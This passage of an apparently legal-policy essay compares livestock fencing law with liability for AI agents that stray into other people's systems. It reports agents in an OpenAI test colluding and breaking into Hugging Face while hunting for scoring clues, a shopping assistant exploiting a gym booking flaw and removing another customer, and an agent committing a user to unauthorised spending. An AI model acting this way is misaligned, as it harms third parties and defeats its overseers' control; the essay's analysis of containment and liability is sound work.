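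Whether a victim's lax security reduces the damages also depends on the type of claim. A burglar generally owes the full amount even if the victim left a window open. A company that carelessly let an agent loose can probably get its damages reduced, because its own wrong was carelessness. Courts have not yet decided which rule applies when an agent bypasses security without being told to.

A few states already give businesses some legal protection for following a published security standard. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has a defence if someone sues it over a data breach. Since 2025, Texas has protected businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages on similar terms. These laws are only partly like lawful-fence laws. They limit the business's liability to its customers after a break-in, but do not entitle it to compensation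 from whoever broke in.

### Bills that would change the rule

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Victims could sue developers over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. The bill would move American law towards the European directive.

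By contrast, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. An injured patient or client would have to sue the professional instead. To qualify, developers would have to publish certain information about how their systems work. Haykel calls this kind of deal a "carrot", because the company gets immunity in return for openness.

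Both bills lapse when the present Congress ends in January unless it passes them first. Their sponsors or successors would have to start again.

A Rhode Island bill (S 358 of 2025) came closest to a true fence-in rule. It would have made developers of powerful models strictly liable to non-users injured by a model's conduct, if that conduct would be a legal wrong if a human did it. This would have helped the wholesaler. Legislators did not pass the bill that year.

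### Gates, signs and letters

American hacking law looks much more like fence-out. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, from the 1980s, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue if their losses reach $5,000 in a year. Whether an entry was unauthorised can depend on whether the computer's owner had put up a barrier.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Georgia police sergeant had not broken the hacking law when he looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. He had a valid login, although he was allowed to use it only for police work. The Court described the test as whether the "gates" were up, letting a person in, or down, keeping him out. They were up for the sergeant, whatever his motive. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a gate must be a technical barrier or could also be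 a rule in a contract or policy.

In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a data company called hiQ was copying public LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn sent a letter telling it to stop, used technical measures against automated copying, and had a robots.txt file, which asks automated programs to stay away from some or all of a site. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the copying was probably still lawful under the hacking statute because anyone could view the profiles without a password.

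If a site requires a password, its owner can bar a visitor by letter. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had given a company permission to enter their Facebook accounts. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could withdraw that permission by letter, which made the company's later visits unauthorised, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

These decisions suggest the following answers in the western states:

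| What the owner did | Is deliberate entry unauthorised? |
|---|---|
| Required a login that the visitor does not have | Yes |
| Sent a letter forbidding entry to password-protected accounts | Yes, under *Power Ventures* |
| Sent a letter about public pages | Probably not, under *hiQ* |
| Put a robots.txt file on public pages | Probably not, under *hiQ* |
| Restricted use in terms of service | Unsettled, though a contract claim may be possible |

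Robots.txt files have also failed as access controls under copyright law. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented the publisher's robots.txt files. He compared such a file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to the lawn.

Contracts can protect a site where hacking law does not, but only against those who have agreed to them. LinkedIn eventually won its case against hiQ on a contract claim, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. But in 2024 a judge rejected Meta's contract claim against the data company Bright Data, because Meta's terms did not cover copying by logged-out users.

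### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading decision on AI agents depended on who enters the computer, a question courts had not needed to answer in the earlier cases. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. Perplexity released the assistant anyway, without identifying text that would have let Amazon detect and block it.

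In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stay out of Amazon customers' password-protected accounts. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026), she found that a user's permission was probably not enough without Amazon's. She also accepted that Amazon's loss included the hours its staff had spent building tools to block Perplexity's Comet. By that reasoning, a landowner could recover part of the cost of a fence from an intruder.

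The Ninth Circuit lifted her order in August. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung had said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy" and suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, according to a report on Stockopedia. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), written by Judge Milan Smith, the court instead treated the assistant as the user's tool. The assistant ran in the browser on the user's own computer. It sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back, but those servers never contacted Amazon's, so the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon.

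Smith also reasoned that courts must read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. He stressed that the ruling was narrow. Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service, Perplexity might still be liable in tort, and a company with more control over its agent might count as the one gaining entry. The case then went back to the lower court.

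As ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out, the Ninth Circuit addressed who had accessed Amazon's site, not whether the access was authorised, so it left Chesney's question about the user's permission unanswered. The law firm WSGR notes that this was the first federal appeals court to consider agents under the hacking statute, and courts elsewhere are free to disagree.

The decision may not help companies whose agents run on their own servers and connect directly to other people's sites. It would not help OpenAI much in a dispute over Hugging Face, because there was no outside user to treat as the person who entered.

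### Why a login wall is weaker than a lawful fence

A farmer with a lawful fence could recover even if the rancher neither intended nor knew that the cow would break through. Hacking law gives a website owner much less protection because it applies only to intentional access. The livestock equivalent would be a law that covers owners who herd cattle onto someone else's land but not those whose cattle stray.

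The wholesaler had a password, the equivalent of a fence, and its $40,000 loss is well above the $5,000 threshold. But it would probably lose, because the retailer never meant its agent to enter a private database, and Smith held that an agent is a tool and not a person who can break this law. Judge John Hinderaker, who also heard the Amazon case, asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent. If neither the agent nor the people behind it had intent, nobody has broken the statute.

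Trespass law has a similar gap. Owners can sue over interference with their computers, but the interference must generally be intentional. California also requires actual harm to the computer or its operation. In 2003, California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's trespass claim against a former employee whose emails to thousands of Intel employees had annoyed the company but had not harmed its computers or disrupted their operation.

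European law refers more explicitly to the digital equivalent of a fence. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional unauthorised access that infringes "a security measure", and Germany's criminal code likewise protects specially secured data. Even weak security can qualify. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for entering a database with a password that the software's maker had left in readable text inside the program. Kansas farmers had to use three strands of number nine wire, but German businesses have no comparable standard for password strength. These laws also require intent, so they would offer little help to the victim of a stray agent.

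### Which rule each jurisdiction resembles

EU law is closest to a fence-in rule, at least for private individuals who suffer a loss the directive covers. Businesses harmed there mostly depend on national laws that require fault. The AI Act adds a duty to contain the most powerful models, but whether it covers internal tests is disputed.

California is more like Kansas after 1986, where owners had to keep their animals behind a lawful fence but paid for crop damage only if they had been careless. SB 53 imposes a limited duty of containment, and AB 316 removes one defense, but a third party must ordinarily still prove negligence to recover. If Bonta wins, the duty of containment will be much broader, but the same party will bear the loss when an agent escapes despite reasonable care.

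In most other American states, AI developers can be liable for negligence, as livestock owners can in Kansas, but they have no general duty to contain AI agents. The few states that bar careless victims from recovering any damages are closer to a fence-out rule.

Britain has moved furthest, but only for self-driving cars. When one causes an accident, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, and the person in the car is not treated as the driver. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes a similar shift of liability from users to developers as AI agents become more autonomous. Parliament has not extended the car rule to software agents, so a British wholesaler would still have to prove that someone was careless.

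## What AI incidents show about the cost of containment

Under the negligence law that covers most AI harms in America, a court must decide what each side could have done to prevent the harm and what that would have cost. Two incidents from the summer of 2026 provide some early evidence. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and in the other, a man's AI assistant removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class.

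### The Hugging Face break-in

For a test of its models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards. It let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research study what went wrong. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the test.

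OpenAI had two warnings before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced it to the test but advised that the test could continue. After a second alarm on 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut that system down, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

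The least disruptive time to prevent the harm was probably just before the restart on 7 July. Keeping the tests off until staff understood what the agents had been doing would have delayed some research. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response, though this is easier to see in hindsight. If staff also receive many alarms that turn out to be harmless, stopping for every one would disrupt work far more than a single pause. OpenAI now accepts that disruption for the most serious alarms, and expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

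OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If so, a precaution the company now uses routinely could have prevented most of the damage. But the METR and Redwood researchers did not check this claim, and it is easier to design monitoring that would catch a past incident than a future one.

Better test design might also have helped. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of them were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents with a task they could solve had less reason to look for ways to cheat. Test designers could remove the impossible tasks, but Wijk and colleagues note that these are not always easy to identify.

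OpenAI spent 3 million hours of AI chip time investigating what its agents had done. Experts told Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, that this was worth between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips, although OpenAI may have taken the time from its existing research budget. On 25 July the company also stopped all training and use of the experimental model that had led the attack.

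Hugging Face could also have prevented some of the harm. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes two flaws, now repaired, in how the company processed user-uploaded datasets. The intruders spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company afterwards improved its alarms so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. On both sides, a faster response to warning signs might have helped as much as a stronger barrier.

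Hugging Face has not published what the damage cost. It replaced stolen credentials, hired outside specialists and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events. According to a SANS article by Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack, it also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because its staff could not tell leftover test code from real malware. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million to support defence work across the site's community. The money was meant for future protection, so the figure does not measure the company's losses.

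Some Hugging Face users could also have helped, with little effort, by not leaving their login credentials exposed on the public internet, where the agents found them. But Hugging Face has many users, and a single careless one can give agents a way in. OpenAI had only one testing programme to watch and had already received two alarms about it. On this evidence, OpenAI was the cheapest cost avoider, though Hugging Face's own repairs were also worth making.

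### The gym booking

In August 2026 an Australian man, whom press reports call Andrew, told ABC News that he had asked his AI assistant to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it removed another customer. He asked it to put that person back, and it told him it could not.

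According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the booking software did not properly check who was allowed to do what. The software's maker was probably the cheapest cost avoider, since one repair would protect every gym that used the software. The gym may have had no way to inspect or change it.

Andrew could also have prevented the harm if his assistant had needed his approval before changing anyone else's booking. He tried to reverse the removal, which suggests he would have refused. However, approving requests takes users some time, and they may stop reading them if an assistant sends too many.

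ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, responded by advising individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to review the agents' actions. It told online services to expect agents to find and exploit flaws quickly, and software makers to scan their products and check users' identities properly. The advice is sensible, but it does not settle who should pay if all three groups ignore it.

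The person who lost the place could not have done any of these things. A fence-out rule assumes that whoever suffers the damage can build the fence. Here only the gym or its software supplier could have built it, but a customer suffered the harm.

### What a few incidents cannot show

These incidents show which precautions were missing and sometimes roughly what they would have cost. They do not show how often agents cause harm, because nobody publishes a count of the tasks that agents finish without trouble. Agents would be very dangerous if two incidents occurred in ten thousand tasks, but safer than most software if the total were ten billion.

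In the tests behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 attacked. These figures don't give a reliable rate of attacks, because the agents were influencing one another, which makes this closer to one accident than to 700. The conditions were also unusual. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer systems during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software its customers use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that outsiders would need complete records and the ability to search training data to learn how often similar things had happened before.

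Prevented harm is even harder to count. A website's operator may never notice that the site turned away a stray agent. Companies also choose which successes to publicise. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* describes how one of the company's models helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but a developer has less reason to announce that it nearly lost control of an agent. Anyone who judged precautions only by published incidents would see most of their failures but few of their successes.

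### The cost of fencing agents out

Website owners keep agents out partly by fixing software flaws before agents find them, and there was far more of this work in 2026. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that by mid-November, public databases listed more than 100,000 new software flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) had cited a forecast of roughly 66,000 for the whole year, which was already 46 per cent above the original forecast.

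VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the increase to AI. Many of these flaws had probably been there for years, so the increase doesn't mean that software became twice as bad. But once a flaw is public, owners have to repair it before someone exploits it.

Attackers use very few published software flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found the first evidence of real attacks for 495 flaws in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4 per cent of the number published. The share was about the same, 14 of 1,061, for flaws found with AI tools. An owner who knew which flaws attackers would choose could ignore almost all the others.

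Owners do not know this in advance, and they have less time than they used to. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. In November, attackers began using a flaw in OpenSSH, a common program for remote logins, within nine hours of its disclosure (Markovic, 2026, *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)*). Small shops usually cannot have someone on duty all night, as a large company can.

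The 1.4 per cent figure may also be a poor guide to AI agents. Criminals tend to prefer flaws they can use against many victims, but an agent with a task to finish may use any flaw it comes across, including one in a little-known booking system that isn't listed in any public database.

AI has made flaws much cheaper to find, but people still have to check and repair them. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, and publishes running totals on a dashboard. It also keeps a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck compared the two in September and returned to the ledger in November:

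| | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |

In a November review, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Anthropic (2026) gives almost the same total of reported flaws, 5,087, but says maintainers had patched 629. The gap in fixes may be partly because Anthropic withholds the details of a ledger entry until its disclosure period ends. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, published in September, Garrity (2026) suspected careless record-keeping instead. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's later criticism against the dashboard and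 found that some of it rested on a misreading.

The ledger's count of repairs rose by only 15 in two months, while the dashboard's rose by 208. On either count, maintainers had repaired at most about 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and Anthropic's models had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws in the same two months.

Human checking is the main bottleneck. Outside security firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws by November. Maintainers then have to check the reports themselves, and they waste time on some of them. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from one of Anthropic's scanning tools, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Claude also tends to overrate the danger. Of the flaws both had rated by September,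 Claude called 91.5 per cent high-severity or critical, while maintainers called 51.3 per cent that.

Large software companies are coping better. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle is fixing flaws several times faster. Garrity thinks advanced AI currently helps defenders more than attackers, which may be true for companies with paid security teams. Everyone else has to wait for a patch and then install it, so the cost of fencing out is falling fastest for those who could already afford it. Barbed wire, by contrast, helped most where farmers had no timber for fences.

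### The cost of containment at the source

Developers can try to make a model less able to do harm. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so other improvements had added 57.5 points and the removal took away 9.5.

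If a model succeeds a tenth less often on a test, the harm it does could fall by less or more than a tenth. The remaining skills might be enough for most break-ins, or the missing skills might be the ones that matter most against well-defended sites. Removing skills could also make the model less useful to people who protect computers, which would be a drawback of containment.

Developers can also limit who uses a model. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model so they could find and repair flaws in important software. Limiting access this way helps only if they finish the repairs before similar models become widely available. The large companies seem to have used the time well, but the slow repairs to open-source software suggest that many volunteers could not.

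Restrictions at the source can also hurt victims. When Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse records of the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. A small business might not have had such a model ready or the equipment to run it.

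The most direct way to contain agents is to run them somewhere more secure. OpenAI is adding several independent barriers around its research systems, monitoring more of its agents' work and building tools to shut tests down quickly. It has not said what this costs, but one of its security engineers told the Black Hat conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", as Forlini reports. The delay may cost OpenAI more than the equipment, because it is racing its competitors.

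Even expensive containment may fail. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. It also reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents.

### An invented example

The evidence does not yet include a full set of costs, so the following figures are invented. Suppose one developer's agents would cause $10 million of harm a year across 10,000 websites if nobody took precautions. Containing the agents would cost the developer $2 million and stop 90 per cent of the harm. Protecting a site would cost its owner $500 and stop 60 per cent of the harm that would otherwise reach it, whether or not the developer had contained its agents.

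| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| Developer only | $2m | $1m | $3m |
| All sites only | $5m | $4m | $9m |
| Developer and all sites | $7m | $0.4m | $7.4m |

Containment by the developer is the best of these choices. Protecting every site as well would cost another $5 million and prevent only $600,000 of harm. After containment, the average site faces $100 of harm a year and would spend $500 to prevent $60 of it.

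But harm is rarely spread so evenly. Suppose that 200 of the sites, perhaps banks and hospitals, carry 80 per cent of it. Protecting only those sites costs $100,000. The best plan now uses both safeguards:

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | $2m | $1m | $3m |
| Developer and the 200 sites | $2.1m | $0.52m | $2.62m |
| The 200 sites only | $0.1m | $5.2m | $5.3m |

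Even after containment, each of the 200 sites faces $4,000 of harm a year, and spending $500 on protection saves it $2,400. The last row shows what happens if containment at the source is impossible, for example because the agents run on a model that anyone can download. Protecting the 200 sites still cuts the total almost in half. Protecting the other 9,800 isn't worthwhile, because each would spend $500 to save about $122.

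With the 200 sites already protected, $5.2 million of harm remains, so spending $2 million on containment is worthwhile if it prevents more than about 38 per cent of that harm, well below the optimistic figure of 90 per cent. The number of developers matters more than the prevention rate. If three developers each had to spend $2 million to contain their share of the same agents, containment would cost $6 million and prevent only $4.68 million of harm, even at the 90 per cent rate.

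The assumption that the safeguards are independent is doubtful, because an agent capable enough to escape its developer may also be better than most at getting into a protected site. The agents in the Hugging Face case got through both companies' defences. If site protection stopped only 20 per cent of the harm that got past the developer, the combined plan would cost $2.94 million, barely less than the $3 million for containment alone.

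The liability rule affects whether anyone would carry out the cheapest plan, which costs $2.62 million. Under plain strict liability, only the developer would act, for a total of $3 million. Only the 200 sites would act if there were no liability, and the total would be $5.3 million. Shavell's example of an accident that both sides could help prevent follows the same pattern. One way to get the cheapest plan without a separate agreement is to make the developer liable but require the 200 sites to meet a security standard before they can claim compensation.

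## Differences between livestock and AI agents that weaken the precedent

Making developers liable but expecting exposed sites to meet a security standard would apply the lawful-fence rule to AI. With cattle, that rule relied on facts that ranchers and farmers could take for granted. A brand usually showed who owned a stray, the owner could afford to pay for the corn it ate, and a fence that stopped this year's cattle would stop next year's. None of this is reliably true of AI agents. They can also cross borders easily and harm strangers who share no neighbourly norms with the people who deployed them.

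### Agents without brands

A brand identifies the owner of stray cattle, but a wholesaler whose order records were corrupted by an agent may have only a network address that leads to a rented server. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence is split between two parties. The victim can see what the agent did but not whose account it ran on. The company that hosts the underlying model has logs for every account but cannot tell from a complaint which session was responsible. Investigators can trace a single incident by combining such records, but agents can cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them.

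Brands identify the owners of cattle, but an AI agent may have no label identifying its deployer. This difference favours fence-out rules, because a fence keeps out cattle whether or not they are branded. However, lawmakers could require deployers to label their agents, just as owners brand their cattle.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed such a label, an identifier for each running instance of a system (a single chat session, for example). *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a label can link an agent to a legal person without making that person's name public, much as a number plate does for a driver. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has a group working on cryptographic signatures that would let a website check who runs a visiting agent. The group aimed to submit its main specifications in April 2026 but was still circulating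 a draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), that September.

Few companies label their agents well. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only seven had stable identifying text and network addresses that a website could check. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

Several bills in Congress would address how AI agents identify themselves or their operators. The June draft of Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would have made providers link each agent to the identity of its human operator, according to CyberScoop. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which three House members introduced in July, would ban software that visits a site without disclosing its identity and purpose, if the visit is likely to damage or burden the site. Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, describes the main drawback of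 compulsory disclosure. Researchers testing whether a shop charges some customers more than others may spoil the test by announcing it.

Rescorla and Barnes's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) proposes a way for sites to separate wanted from unwanted traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. That would protect the researchers but would not help the wholesaler find anyone to sue.

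Labels also work best on agents that follow the rules. An agent that gets in with stolen credentials shows the site somebody else's identity. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference code, where the agent will read it. The model's host then searches its logs from a narrow period for that phrase to find the account running the agent. If a dishonest deployer might filter out odd phrases, investigators can instead use features of the content that the agent needs for its task. The method worked well in the researchers' tests, but it requires a cooperative host and an agent that is still active. A wholesaler that discovers the damage a week later may be too late to trace the agent.

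Tracing an agent to a company doesn't always reveal whose task it was doing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that acts through an account several people share. This matters less for liability to a third party such as the wholesaler, who can sue the company without knowing which employee gave the order.

So AI agents' lack of a brand does not defeat the comparison, but a fence-in rule would need to be paired with a labelling law. Liability alone would encourage deployers to stay anonymous, since only those that labelled their agents would pay damages. Lawmakers could correct this by fining anyone who runs an unlabelled agent, even if it has done no harm, with exemptions for supervised research and journalism.

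### Several companies in place of one herd owner

Cattle do not always have a single responsible party either. Ranchers graze their herds on rented land, and some pay others to feed and look after their animals. Ellickson cites the general rule that only the possessor of the livestock, not the owner of the land they escaped from, is strictly liable when they trespass. A landlord might still be liable if his negligence contributed to the trespass. In a 1980 Indiana case, a landlord who knew little about his tenant's horse owed nothing when it got out.

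This fits two of the parties behind an AI agent fairly well. A cloud company that rents out servers resembles the landlord, and the deployer resembles the tenant who has the animals. The developer is harder to place. A breeder who sells a bull loses control of it, but a developer often keeps the model on its own servers, where it can change the model or shut it down. Haykel argues that developers are often the cheapest cost avoiders because they control the system's design, training data and safety procedures. If courts copied the possessor rule literally and held only the deployer liable, they would often miss the party best able to prevent the harm.

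The better reading is that possession mattered because the person who had the cattle could restrain them. By that reasoning, a developer that hosts the model and a deployer that decides which systems the agent can reach both possess the agent. A legislature could let the wholesaler recover the full $40,000 from either company and leave the two companies to divide the loss between them.

Grazing leases show how AI developers and deployers might divide liability. The agent for many of Shasta County's timberland owners put a "hold harmless" clause in his standard lease, which required the rancher to reimburse the landowner for any claim. AI developers can put the same clause in their contracts with deployers, but it protects them only if the deployer can pay. A developer that might have to pay for an insolvent deployer would have a reason to ask about that deployer's insurance before selling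 it access.

Where there is no contract, Yao would divide the blame using the record of what the user and the agent did. In one of the paper's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight it committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised the outreach but not the payment. A similar record would show that the retailer asked only for public prices, which would suggest that the deployer or developer was to blame when the agent entered a private database. The wholesaler should not have to wait for that analysis, especially as the companies hold the records. The number of parties therefore affects how they share the cost among themselves, but it is a weak reason for leaving the cost with the victim.

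### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so other people can run copies on their own computers. The developer cannot recall those copies, repair them or see what they are doing. This is the strongest reason against applying a fence-in rule to developers, because that rule assumes the person who pays for the damage could still have restrained the animal.

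The possessor rule would apply to deployers of open-weight models, who can restrain the models they deploy. Many of these deployers can also be found. Chocron and colleagues' method works on open models that deployers rent from a hosting company, but not on models that deployers run on their own machines. People who want to avoid responsibility could run the models themselves, though they would have to buy or rent the equipment.

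The developer can still take precautions, but only before release. It can test the model, keep the parameters private, or remove dangerous abilities, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A negligence rule could hold the developer liable for a careless release. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the situations where products liability has limited reach, which is another reason to rely on negligence here.

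Strict liability would go too far. A developer that had to pay for everything strangers did with copies of its models would probably stop publishing them. That would be a loss to the public too, because Hugging Face's staff needed a downloadable model to investigate the break-in.

The livestock precedent fails for the developers of open models, then, although it holds for the people who deploy them.

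### Losses larger than the defendant can pay

A mature Hereford cow eats about 30 pounds of feed a day, based on a figure Ellickson cites. The cow is worth far more than a day's grazing, and a farmer with a valid claim can hold it until the owner pays. Nobody can hold an AI agent in the same way, because its deployer can start another copy. One weakness in a widely used model could also cause thousands of losses at once.

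The following figures are invented. A developer worth $500 million has a model that operates around 100,000 businesses, and each business has a 1 per cent chance every year of losing $100,000 to it. The average harm is $100 million a year whether the losses happen separately or together:

| | Losses happen separately | One weakness causes them all |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | About 1,000 businesses lose money every year | All 100,000 lose money together, once in 100 years on average |
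| Average harm per year | $100m | $100m |
| Largest likely bill | A little over $100m | $10bn |
| Average the developer pays under strict liability | $100m, from each year's income | $5m |

If the losses happen together, the developer's expected liability is only $5 million a year, because it has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing the $500 million it has and cannot lose more than that. Suppose it could remove the danger by spending $20 million a year. Liability would give it a strong reason to do so if the losses happened separately, but if they happened together, the precaution would cost more than the liability it avoided. A fence-in rule would then neither compensate most victims nor make the developer careful.

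Compulsory insurance could help with both problems. If the law required $2 billion of cover, an insurer would need to charge at least $20 million a year for a 1 per cent risk. Adding the $5 million average risk to its own assets would bring the developer's cost to $25 million, and the $20 million precaution would become worthwhile. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution and lowers the premium when it has. Victims would still get only $2.5 billion of their $10 billion in losses.

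Insurers may also refuse to sell the cover. They make money by insuring many people whose losses happen at different times, but a weakness shared by many AI agents can cause losses all at once. Since January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. If enough insurers use such clauses and nobody sells separate cover, a compulsory-insurance law would effectively ban every developer without billions of dollars of its own.

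The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different remedy in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Courts would award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, for smaller harms if the same conduct risked a disaster too large to insure. In the example without insurance, the developer escapes liability for an average of $95 million a year in harm because it could never pay for it. Suppose the same weakness also causes one small incident a year, costing $1 million. A court could add $95 million to the damages for each such incident, which would give the developer a strong financial reason to spend the $20 million.

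Livestock law has a modest precedent for this. An 1850 California statute let a farmer with a lawful fence collect double damages for a second trespass, and Ellickson found a similar rule in Nevada for negligent owners. But doubling the value of damaged crops is much easier than estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, though Weil's supporters can cite a 1993 case in which the Court upheld a far larger multiple, partly because of the harm that might have followed.

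A more practical objection is that the proposal depends on small incidents coming to light. Ramakrishnan worries about reluctance to disclose risks, and a $95 million penalty for reporting a $1 million accident would greatly increase that reluctance.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes "A-corps", companies that AI agents would run and identifiable people would own. An A-corp could hold property and pay damages from it, so victims would have something to seize. This would restore some of the security a farmer had in an impounded cow, but an owner could leave very little money in the company unless the law set a minimum.

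None of these devices enables a $500 million company to pay for a $10 billion loss. The precedent fails for harm on that scale, and lawmakers would have to rely on safety rules that apply before the harm occurs, with public money or an industry fund to compensate victims. The precedent remains useful for the much more common losses that a solvent company can pay.

### Harm that does not involve crossing a boundary

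Strict liability for straying cattle developed around damage to grass and corn. Ellickson learned of no trespass in Shasta County that had injured anyone, and two insurance adjusters could remember only one injury claim, from a cow that stepped on someone's foot. AI agents cause a wider variety of harm. Haykel describes a software company whose support chatbot invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, after which many customers cancelled. Yao discusses complaints that a companion chatbot encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves.

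Courts have extended the cattle rule to some injuries to people. In a 1974 California case about closed range, the owner of a trespassing bull was strictly liable when it trampled a night watchman, because such an injury was foreseeable. By the same reasoning, a company whose AI agent broke into a hospital's records and changed a prescription could be liable for the patient's injury as well as for restoring the file.

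The livestock precedent fits privacy losses less well. An agent that copies a patient's file has crossed a boundary, but no fence viewer could put a price on the patient's loss, and nobody can make the information private again. Legislators could settle the valuation question without abandoning the rule by setting a fixed sum for each exposed record.

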